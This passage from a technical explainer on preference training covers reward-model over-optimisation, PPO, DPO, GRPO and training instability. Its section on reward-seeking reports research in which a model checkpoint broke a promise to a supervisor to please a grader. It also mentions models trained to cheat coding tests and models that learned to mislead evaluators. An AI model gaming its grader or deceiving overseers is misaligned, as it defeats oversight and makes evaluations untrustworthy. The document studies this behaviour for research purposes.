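The same policies could still have become more helpful, so stopping training earlier would have reduced the exaggerated replies but left the model less helpful. Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests.

### Reward and distance from the starting model

In these experiments, the reward model's score rose almost linearly with the square root of the KL divergence for much of training, so doubling the gain in reward took about four times the divergence.

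For small changes in a policy, reward grows in proportion to the change, while KL divergence grows in proportion to its square. Suppose a policy only chooses between long and short answers, starts by writing long ones half the time, and scores one point more for each long answer. Raising the share of long answers to 60% increases the average reward by 0.1 and produces a KL divergence of 0.020. Raising it to 70% doubles the reward gain to 0.2 but roughly quadruples the divergence to 0.082. Even the first small changes in the right direction increase reward because the starting model has not been trained for it.

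Bai and colleagues took the straight line as a sign that most RLHF training stays within this range of small changes. They suggested that the line might distinguish training that shifts a model toward behaviour it already has from training that teaches it new skills. This is still a conjecture, though it would fit OpenAI's description of InstructGPT as unlocking existing abilities.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues replaced the approximation with an exact formula. For the best possible policy at a given penalty,

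$$\text{gain in reward} = \lambda \left[ \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi^*) \right]$$

The square-root rule follows if rewards have a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, which real rewards usually don't. The researchers can estimate this limit by scoring samples from the starting model. They compared it with the results of several methods on a safety task and a summarisation task. Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ responses, came close to the limit. PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short, so their policies had moved further from the starting model than was needed for the reward they achieved.

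### The laws of over-optimisation

These relations describe the reward model's score, which can rise while real quality falls. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured both in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Having people judge every stage of every run would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold standard" reward model. They used it to label pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised policies against the small models and scored the results with the gold-standard model.

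They found that the gold-standard score first rises and then falls. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the curves fit two simple formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ reflects how quickly optimisation improves quality, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. Each method has its own pair of values, which change smoothly with the size of the reward model. Quality reached a higher peak with larger reward models.

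This example uses best-of-n sampling with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, and assumes that the small reward model's own score rises by one point per unit of $d$. The number of samples, $n$, comes from the standard formula $\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - (n-1)/n$.

| $d$ | KL divergence | Samples per answer | Reward model's score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
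| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 4 | 0 |

True reward peaks at $d = 2$ and falls back to its starting value at $d = 4$, where the reward model's score is the highest in the table. The reward model overstates true reward by $0.25d^2$, so the error grows in proportion to the KL divergence. The first few steps lengthen responses with content that was missing, and later steps add mostly padding.

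Choosing the best of six answers achieves three-quarters of the possible gain, but achieving all of it takes 147 answers. Jan Leike converts these numbers into performance taxes of 500% and 14,600%. Best-of-n sampling may be nearly optimal for a given divergence, but it needs the extra computation every time someone uses the model, whereas reinforcement learning moves that computation into training.

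The curve for reinforcement learning falls more slowly after its peak than the curve for best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling loses its whole gain at twice its peak's distance from the starting model, and reinforcement learning at $e$ times, or about 2.7 times. But reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model to achieve the same improvement, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method can't serve as a limit for the other.

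Gao and colleagues could measure over-optimisation because they treated the gold-standard model as correct by definition. Their scaling laws therefore cover the mistakes a reward model makes in learning from its raters, but not the raters' own mistakes. If human raters overvalue length, a gold-standard model standing in for them may do so too, and the researchers would then have counted padding as real quality.

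### What benchmarks miss

Developers can compare reward models by their accuracy on benchmarks of labelled responses. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports top scores of 94% on RewardBench and 84% on RewardBench 2. It also cites earlier findings that accurate reward models do not always work well for reinforcement learning. The paper suggests this is because benchmarks mostly test whether a reward model can tell better responses from worse ones, and rarely test whether it gives equally good responses the same score.

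One of their examples is the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". A public Skywork reward model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, got −18.8. The scores of the right answers differ by up to 18 points, so a policy trained on them would have a stronger incentive to name famous players than to name winners. The model would still look respectable on a benchmark, because in 10 of the 12 pairings of a right answer with a wrong one, the right answer scored more than three points higher.

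Viswanathan and colleagues prove that a reward model can rank every better response above every worse one and still score equally good responses differently. The policy can learn from these differences even though they have nothing to do with quality. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that variation in rewards helps only if it comes from differences in quality, in reply to other researchers who had proposed that rewards must vary widely to provide a strong training signal.

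Another weakness appears when users want different things. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) collected sets of four responses in different styles, along with requests that each called for one of the four. A terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits someone who wants precise legal wording, while a long, casual one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. A reward model that generally favours longer responses will get the first request wrong.

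Of the 24 reward models tested, the best at choosing between two responses was right 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The best at picking the right response out of four succeeded 49% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Language models wrote both the requests and the responses, and people inspected only a fifth of the sets, so some of the counted errors may be debatable. Even so, these scores are low for a component that has to judge whatever the policy writes for any user. The four-response test is also closer to training, where the reward model has to pick out good responses from many and a single overrated one can win.

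### What the remedies achieve

Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces errors that differ between them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if the errors are unbiased, training against a large enough ensemble approaches the result of training on the true reward. Averaging four models with independent errors halves the typical error. Because errors act exponentially, halving an undeserved point of reward at $\lambda = 0.25$ cuts its effect from a factor of 55 to 7.4.

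However, reward models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. If the labelers prefer longer answers, for example, every model in an ensemble would learn that preference. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four models reduces the typical error by only 21%, and adding more can never reduce it by more than 29%. Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite experiments in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation, and others in which it persisted because the members shared errors.

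Viswanathan and colleagues propose grouping responses whose scores are too close to tell apart and giving every response in a group the same reward. To measure how much each score fluctuates, they run the reward model repeatedly with random parts of its network switched off. In a simulation that mixed a reward for following instructions with an irrelevant reward for style, ordinary training pushed style too far and made instruction following worse, while grouping largely prevented this. In more realistic training, tested on instruction following and mathematics, grouping was never significantly worse than using the raw scores and often much better. It needs no new labels and no retraining of the reward model. But it can't remove an error as large as the 18-point gap between two Wimbledon champions if the reward model produces that gap consistently.

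Collecting fresh labels addresses the cause more directly. During training, a policy soon writes responses that score higher than almost anything in the original data, and the reward model has had few examples to learn from in that range. Bai and colleagues therefore had crowdworkers compare responses from their newest policies, added these comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies about once a week. Because RLHF makes a policy's responses less varied, they collected labels on several snapshots at once. Crowdworkers rated the resulting models as significantly better, and a comparison that held the amount of data fixed supported this result. This remedy raises the development tax most, since every round needs new human judgments.

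Early stopping requires no extra resources by itself. In the worked example, stopping at $d = 2$ instead of $d = 4$ preserves the entire gain. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping and did not improve the best trade-off between true reward and distance. It is hard to know when to stop because the score the developer sees keeps rising. A second reward model trained on separate data gives a warning, though possibly a late one. Human comparisons of snapshots give a better warning but cost more.

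### Aiming at the scorer's approval

A policy can learn to pad its answers without representing anything about the reward model, because training made long answers more probable. It can also learn to work out what its grader rewards and then do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls this reward-seeking and measures it by how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader.

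Suppose a model that writes long answers came to believe that its grader now rewarded short ones, while users still wanted long ones. A reward-seeking model would switch to short answers, but a model that wrote long answers out of habit or to serve its users would continue to do so.

The distinction affects which remedies work. If a developer corrects the reward model's bias toward length and resumes training, a habit of padding should fade, but a reward-seeker would adapt to the corrected scores and keep pursuing reward. It would also do well on alignment tests that it expects a grader to score, so those tests would be poor evidence of how it behaves without one.

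To change a model's beliefs, Højmark and colleagues trained it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. In one version, OpenAI's code grader rewards single quotation marks in programs and users prefer double ones. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each version and compared the code the two copies wrote. The documents had to contrast the grader's preferences with someone else's, because when they described only one party's preferences, models tended to infer that everyone else shared them.

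They applied this method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. When the documents set these other parties against one another, the results changed much less over the run.

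In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty. It did so 9% of the time when the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted the task finished. An early checkpoint broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task rather than honesty thus multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 67 late in training and by about 2 early on. The late checkpoint had a similarly high rate of broken promises before it trained on any documents, so the main change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty.

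Tests on models with known preferences give the method some support. Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one each to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership, and the measurement correctly identified the first and third. The user-pleasing model leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks, perhaps because its training had not fully worked. In two models that another group had trained to cheat on coding tests, the average shift toward the grader's preference also rose, from 33 to 86 points in one and from 2 to 15 in the other.

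The o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result can also mean the documents failed to change the model's beliefs in a usable way. So far, there is evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but not that it generally does.

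Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, provides a mathematical framework for why traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose a run has 10,000 episodes. If they all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there can be rewarded 10,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, each such trick can be rewarded at most 100 times, while a strategy of working out what the grader rewards can succeed in all 10,000 episodes. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a toy model, reaches a similar hypothesis that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first.

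It is unclear how much of this applies to preference rewards. The graders in the documents about o3 were programs that check code, so the figures do not measure how a chatbot treats a model of human preferences. The nearest evidence is a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, described by Højmark and colleagues. They used invented documents to teach a model what reward models prefer, and the model then behaved accordingly. Models can therefore act on beliefs about a preference-based scorer, but here the researchers had planted them.

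The argument about variety is more general, and its implications for RLHF are mixed. Chat prompts are very diverse, which should favour reward-seeking. But one reward model usually scores them all, and if it overrates length, padding raises reward in almost every environment and requires no reasoning about the grader. Rubrics written for each prompt make fixed habits less effective and guessing the criteria more effective. If the prediction is right, replacing a single reward model with rubrics could reduce padding but make reward-seeking more likely.

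## Why the reinforcement learning step is unstable and what replaces it

A policy can exploit a reward model's errors only if training raises the reward, and in many runs it doesn't. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) describes one run in which the average reward fell from 0.567 to 0.199 within two training steps. In another run, which used a modified algorithm, the reward fell from 0.673 to almost zero, and the researchers did not identify the cause. After a collapse, the developer has to return to an earlier checkpoint, guess what went wrong and try again, and each failed attempt adds to the alignment tax.

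### One PPO update

In each cycle of PPO, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. After each token, the value function, also a language model, predicts the final score, and changes in its prediction indicate which tokens helped. An optimiser then adjusts the policy to make those tokens more likely.

A token's advantage measures how much it helped. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, calculate it by adding up the changes in the prediction from that token onward:

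$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots, \qquad \delta_t = R_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

Here $V_t$ is the prediction just before token $t$, and $R_t$ is any reward given at that token. The factors $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ reduce the weight of later changes. For example, a three-token response might have a final score of 2.0, with $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$.

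| Token | Prediction before | Prediction after | Change ($\delta_t$) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 1.5 | +0.5 | 0.94 |
| Second | 1.5 | 1.3 | −0.2 | 0.47 |
| Third | 1.3 | 2.0 (actual score) | +0.7 | 0.70 |

The second token lowered the prediction, but its advantage is still positive because the response ended better than the value function expected.

The KL penalty affects the advantage through $R_t$. If the policy gave the first token a probability of 0.20 and the reference model gave it 0.10, the penalty at InstructGPT's weight of 0.02 is 0.02 × ln 2, or about 0.014. This lowers the token's advantage from 0.94 to 0.93.

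Writing responses is slow, so PPO usually makes several updates from the same batch. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. PPO therefore tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ of each token's current probability to its probability at the time of writing, and maximises

$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)$$

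The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. With the usual $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.20 when the policy wrote it:

| Advantage | Current probability | Ratio | Unclipped | Clipped | Remaining push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.94 | 0.22 | 1.1 | 1.03 | 1.03 | Upward |
| +0.94 | 0.26 | 1.3 | 1.22 | 1.13 | None |
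| −0.94 | 0.14 | 0.7 | −0.66 | −0.75 | None |
| −0.94 | 0.26 | 1.3 | −1.22 | −1.13 | Downward |

In the second row, the smaller value is 1.13, which no longer depends on the current probability, so this token stops pushing its probability up. In the last row, a harmful token has become more likely, and taking the minimum keeps the full push to lower its probability. Clipping stops a token's own update from pushing it further outside the range, but updates for other tokens can still do so because they change the same parameters.

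Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, scoring an untrained random policy 0 and the best result 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with the clip and −0.39 without it, largely because of one task on which the unclipped version did far worse than the random policy. Changing the clip's width, $\varepsilon$, lowered the average to 0.76 at 0.1 and 0.70 at 0.3.

### Four models and more than twenty details

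PPO holds four models in memory at once: the policy and the value function, which it trains, and the reward model and the reference model, which stay frozen. By a common rule of thumb, a parameter in training takes 16 bytes of memory, for its value, its gradient and the optimiser's records, while a frozen one takes 2. Supervised fine-tuning of a model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs about 112 GB. PPO with four models of this size needs about 252 GB, plus working memory for generating text.

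Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) ran into this limit with a 6.9-billion-parameter policy in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, and moved the reward and reference models to slower main memory even on a machine with eight H100 chips. Their project was the first to openly reproduce how results improved with model size in OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries. They list more than 20 implementation details, many of which would look harmless to someone writing the code.

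Dropout, a standard technique, switches off random parts of a network during training. This makes the same policy give the same token a different probability each time, so the PPO ratio differs from 1 before any update has happened. Programmers also often reuse the token that marks the end of a response as padding to make responses equally long. Because the training code ignores padding, the model never learns to stop.

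The reward model's output is also easy to misread, because the model produces a number at every token but only the number at the end marker is a meaningful score. In one example, that score was 0.65, while the number two tokens earlier was −1.83. With such details handled correctly, one learning rate worked for every model size and training stage, and the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model.

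Results also depend on the random seed, which sets the order of the data and other random choices. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model three times with the same method. Accuracy on school mathematics averaged 61.0%, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points, which is larger than many published differences between algorithms. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) found that a bug in seed handling had hidden the variation between seeds by making supposedly independent runs identical. With the bug fixed, the standard deviation reached 2 points.

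### DPO: preference training without reinforcement learning

In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train on preferences without a reward model, a value function or any sampling. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the known form of the best policy under a KL penalty, in which each response's probability under the reference model is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divided by a constant $Z$. Solving for the reward gives

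$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

Nobody can calculate $Z$, which sums over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry rule uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta \ln Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting this difference into the reward model's loss, with the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$, gives the DPO loss:

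$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The policy now serves as its own reward model, and training resembles supervised fine-tuning on pairs. Training requires only the policy and the reference model, which take up 126 GB of memory in the 7-billion-parameter example, half as much as PPO. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) puts PPO's training cost at four to eight times that of direct methods.

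The loss depends only on the gap between the two terms, so it can fall even if the preferred response becomes less likely. Suppose training doubles the preferred response's probability and halves the other's. Their relative odds rise fourfold, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63. The loss falls by the same amount if the preferred response drops to 80% of its original probability and the other drops to 20% of its own. In this second case, the probability that both responses lose goes to responses that no labeler compared.

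DPO trains on a fixed set of response pairs, so it gets no feedback on new kinds of responses the policy starts to produce. PPO would eventually sample some of those responses and score them with the reward model. Unlike PPO, DPO also can't learn from prompts without labels. Developers can repeat DPO with fresh pairs from the latest policy, but then they have to sample and judge responses again.

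DPO and RLHF are equivalent only under certain conditions, which *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) examines. The modified loss it proposes had a win rate of 25.15% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation, only slightly above DPO's 24.60%.

### How DPO compares with reinforcement learning

Direct comparisons do not settle whether PPO or DPO is better. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, one study found PPO superior after careful tuning, while Ivison and colleagues found that DPO can match PPO when the preference data is good. They gained 8% from better data and 2.5% from using PPO instead of DPO. On those figures, a developer with a limited budget should improve its preference data before paying for PPO.

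Li ran about 240 controlled experiments with Qwen 2.5 models, mostly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The main comparison includes SGRPO, a form of GRPO, but not PPO. SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and adjusts for length.

| Accuracy on GSM8K (%) | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 76.4 |
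| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run |

In Li's tests, reinforcement learning beat DPO by 8.9 points at 1.5 billion parameters but trailed slightly at 0.5 billion. SimPO went from worst to best as the models grew. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* recommends SimPO as the default for most developers, which would have been poor advice for Li's smaller models. Li also compared 20 versions of the DPO loss at 1.5 billion parameters, with five seeds each, and none was significantly better than the original.

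Some of these differences reflect answer format more than reasoning. A 3-billion-parameter starting model scored 62.9% under lenient marking but 10.7% when the answer had to appear in the required form. Five methods whose scores spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K scored within 0.54 points of one another on MATH, a harder set of problems. All of these tests have correct answers, so they provide little evidence about which algorithm would produce the better assistant.

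### REINFORCE and GRPO

Another way to simplify PPO is to keep sampling but drop the value function. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, raises the probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward minus a baseline. The baseline can simply be the average reward in the batch. Basic REINFORCE makes one update per batch, so it needs no ratio or clip.

GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses the group's average score as the baseline. It keeps PPO's ratio and clip, and usually applies the KL penalty as a separate term instead of subtracting it from the reward. Suppose four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6, an average of 3:

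| Response | Score | Score minus average | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −2 | −1.07 |
| B | 2 | −1 | −0.53 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 6 | +3 | +1.60 |

Training makes D more likely and A and B less likely, while C has no effect. If all four had the same score, the policy would learn nothing from the prompt.

Some versions divide by the standard deviation, as in the last column, so scores of 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.05 would give exactly the same values there as scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6. A reward model that scores equally good responses slightly differently would then cause updates as large as those for real differences in quality. *DeepSeek-V3.2* only subtracts the average, so the updates for the first set of scores would be 100 times smaller than those for the second.

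Four 7-billion-parameter models take 252 GB of memory, and dropping the value function, which is one of the four, reduces that to 140 GB. The saving is smaller when the value function is small relative to the policy. InstructGPT's value function had 6 billion parameters and its policy had 175 billion, so by the same rule of thumb the value function took up only about 3% of the memory.

The tradeoff is that GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it can't distinguish helpful tokens from harmful ones within that response. PPO gave the three tokens in the earlier example advantages of 0.94, 0.47 and 0.70. If a good 1,000-token answer contains one false sentence, GRPO rewards that sentence too. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) describes GRPO as highly sensitive to its settings, and cites earlier work on PPO in which the value function was critical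 to stability.

*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) compared GRPO, REINFORCE and PPO on models that search for information before answering. GRPO runs frequently collapsed, while REINFORCE and PPO runs converged. However, PPO's value function made biased predictions that often failed to penalise redundant searches. PPO did better than GRPO on questions that need one fact but worse on questions that combine several.

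Making several updates per batch also makes training unstable. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), typical runs with several updates collapsed or diverged within 200 steps. With a single update, 8 of 45 runs failed, and none of the 25 runs that used 1,024 responses per step did. A single update keeps the ratio at exactly 1, so clipping never takes effect, and the stability must have come from small steps averaged over many responses.

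But taking only one update per batch does not always keep training stable. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), GRPO collapsed under this setting, and even with a weak KL penalty its reward crashed to zero around step 900. Training remained stable when a filter excluded tokens to which the policy already assigned very high probability. The penalty limits the average change in the policy, so a few extreme updates can still ruin it.

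### When two programs disagree about the same model

Much of the 2025 and 2026 work on instability traces it to the software rather than the learning rule. Developers generate responses with a program built for speed, such as vLLM or SGLang, and calculate updates with another, such as FSDP or Megatron. The two programs compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, even though they load the same parameters.

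The cause is rounding. Bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, has no number between 256 and 258, so adding 1 to 256 gives 256, even if it is done twice. Adding the two 1s together first and then adding 256 gives 258. Each program adds up long lists of numbers in whatever order is fastest, and that order can change with the number of requests it handles at once.

In one example from *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers", but after "states" the training software assigned a higher probability to a colon and line break than to "that".

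A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences can compound. If one program gives every token a probability 1% higher than the other does, then over 1,000 tokens they disagree by a factor of

$$1.01^{1000} \approx 21{,}000$$

This is the worst case. If each difference is equally likely to be 1% up or down, most of them cancel, and the two programs typically disagree by a factor of about 1.4 after 1,000 tokens. The main danger is differences that mostly go in the same direction, along with rare large ones. In the same study, the two programs' probabilities for some tokens differed by a factor of nearly 2.7.

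To isolate the effect, the researchers built VeXact, a sampling program whose probabilities exactly match the training software's. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter model with REINFORCE twice, changing only the sampling program, from vLLM to VeXact. With vLLM, the reward rose to 0.574 and then fell to 0.255, and accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 29.3% to 6.7%. With VeXact, training remained stable and reached a reward of 0.753 and an accuracy of 53.4%.

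GRPO's clip did not prevent the same problem in a smaller model. The clip needs the probability each token had when it was generated, which a developer can take from the sampling software or recalculate with the training software. The reward stayed at about 0.93 in the matched run. With recalculated probabilities, it dropped from 0.87 to about 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered and later collapsed to nearly zero. Using the sampler's own probabilities prevented the final collapse, but the reward still fell to around 0.4.

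Recalculating the probabilities with the training software fails because it treats the responses as if a slightly different policy had written them. Using the sampler's probabilities fixes this, but each update still improves the policy as the training software calculates it, and the sampling software, which writes the next responses, calculates it slightly differently. In the first ten steps of one test, 17.3% of token probabilities moved opposite to the direction their advantages called for, compared with none when the software matched.

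The usual warning sign, KL divergence from the policy that generated each batch, also failed to reveal the problem. During the first 700 steps with recalculated probabilities, the measured divergence stayed close to that of the healthy run, although the reward was already falling.

### DeepSeek's recipe

*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes changes to GRPO that kept training stable over thousands of steps. The first corrects the KL penalty, which developers estimate from sampled tokens. A common formula pushes a token's log-probability up too strongly when the policy makes the token much less likely than the reference model does. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the policy gives it 0.001, the push has a strength of 0.1/0.001 − 1 = 99. DeepSeek multiplies the estimate by the PPO ratio, which makes the gradient unbiased. In this example, the push falls to ln 100, or about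 4.6, if the policy has not changed since it wrote the response.

DeepSeek also found that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in mathematics. A program can check the answers, so over-optimisation is less dangerous than with a learned reward model.

DeepSeek's second change leaves a response out of the update only if it has a negative advantage and the current policy gives its tokens much lower probabilities than the sampler did. The test averages the log of the ratio between the two probabilities over all tokens, so a steady 1% difference counts the same in a response of 10 tokens as in one of 1,000. Because the comparison uses the sampler's probabilities, it detects both differences between the sampling and training software and changes in the policy since the response was written. DeepSeek reasons that a model learns most from its own mistakes, but that mistakes it would no longer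 make can destabilise training.

The next remedy applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token through only a few of many small sub-networks called experts. If two experts are nearly tied, a rounding difference between sampling and training can change which one the router picks, and the update then adjusts parameters that weren't used to generate the token. DeepSeek records which experts were used in sampling and makes the training software use the same ones. It calls this step crucial and has used it since its DeepSeek-V3-0324 model.

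Samplers often exclude very unlikely tokens and scale up the probabilities of the rest. If the remaining tokens have a total probability of 0.9, a token at 0.45 rises to 0.50. Training software that still uses 0.45 is then off by 10% on that token, far more than a typical rounding error. As a final change, DeepSeek saves the list of allowed tokens and applies it during training as well.

### Newer remedies

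Most other methods leave the software difference in place and correct for it. The standard correction multiplies each token's contribution by its probability in the training software divided by its probability in the sampler. This is right on average but very noisy. If the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.001 and the training software gives it 0.1, that token counts 100 times as much as a token to which both programs give the same probability.

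Capping the weight reduces the noise. Yu and colleagues found that rounding errors change this weight much more for tokens the model was unsure about, so a single cap mostly affects those tokens. They therefore lower the cap as the token's probability $p$ rises, to $1 + 2.3(1-p)$. This allows a weight of up to 3.07 at a probability of 0.1 but only 1.23 at 0.9. They tested the method on three mixture-of-experts models, averaging accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks:

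| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| None | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact weight | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Single cap | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Discard tokens outside a fixed range | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Cap that depends on probability | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

The gains over no correction are 1.3 to 3.8 points, and some of the new method's leads over the next best are within the variation between seeds. A badly chosen correction lowers scores much more than a good one raises them. When Yu and colleagues lowered the single cap from 2 to 1.13, the first model's average fell to 8.9, far below its score before training. In their tests, a more precise number format, which other researchers had recommended, barely changed the results.

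VeXact gave its developers a standard for checking which corrections work. Capping the weights of individual tokens and also rejecting whole responses with large accumulated differences came close to the matched run. They caution that without such a standard, developers choose the thresholds for these corrections largely by trial and error.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) attributes more of the instability to the optimisation itself. It found that the software difference grows as training becomes noisier, and that a surge in average response length is an early sign of instability. Cutting the learning rate when the surge began kept training stable and gave better peak results than the standard correction. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces PPO's clip with a different limit on updates. Training with this limit remained stable in five large experiments in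 which the usual methods were often unstable. It also outperformed those methods, even when only they reused the sampler's choice of experts.

The most direct solution is to make the two programs compute the same probabilities. VeXact gives up some speed to do this, but the slowdown is shrinking. *Detent* (2026) describes a way to keep results the same regardless of how many requests run together, while running at close to normal speed. It also lists several other systems whose sampling and training probabilities match exactly. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company rewrote its core numerical routines so that results match bit for bit across pretraining, post-training and everyday use, with minimal loss of speed.

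DeepSeek also uses reinforcement learning for less of its pipeline. V3.2's training ended with one GRPO stage that mixed reasoning, tool use and human preferences. For V4, DeepSeek still trains specialists with GRPO, but then combines more than ten of them into one model by on-policy distillation. The final model writes its own responses, and training moves its probabilities for every possible next token toward those of the relevant specialist. This training signal is much less noisy than a reward because it provides a target for each token instead of one number for the whole response. However, if a specialist has learned to pad its answers, the final model will learn to do so too.

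### What remains of the 2022 worry

The low-tax claim of 2022 depended on developers being able to run the reinforcement learning step reliably. The software problem was probably never severe for short conversational answers, because even a constant 1% difference per token compounds to a factor of only 2.7 over 100 tokens. Most of the collapses described here occurred in training on mathematics, where responses can run to thousands of tokens.

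The known causes of instability on long responses now have workable remedies, and DeepSeek's thousands of steps suggest that a well-equipped company can keep a large run stable. The remaining tax is mostly in development, which includes building the matched software, choosing the thresholds and paying for failed attempts. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) calls the field's understanding of large-scale reinforcement learning "more art than science". It puts the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, at 100,000 H800 chip-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. At $2 an hour, that is $200,000 for one successful run, or $1 million if it takes five attempts. Smaller developers without the matched software can use DPO instead, but they give up fresh samples.

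Stabilising training does not prevent a model from learning the wrong behaviour. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, training ran without failures, but the models still learned to mislead their evaluators. Better engineering can even make this problem worse, because a stable run can keep increasing a flawed reward for thousands of steps, when an unstable one might have collapsed before over-optimisation set in.

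The two kinds of failure also look different to a developer. A software fault usually makes the reward fall eventually, and disappears when the developer repeats the run with matched programs. When the reward model is at fault, the reward keeps rising and matching the programs makes no difference.

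## What preference training does to a model's other abilities

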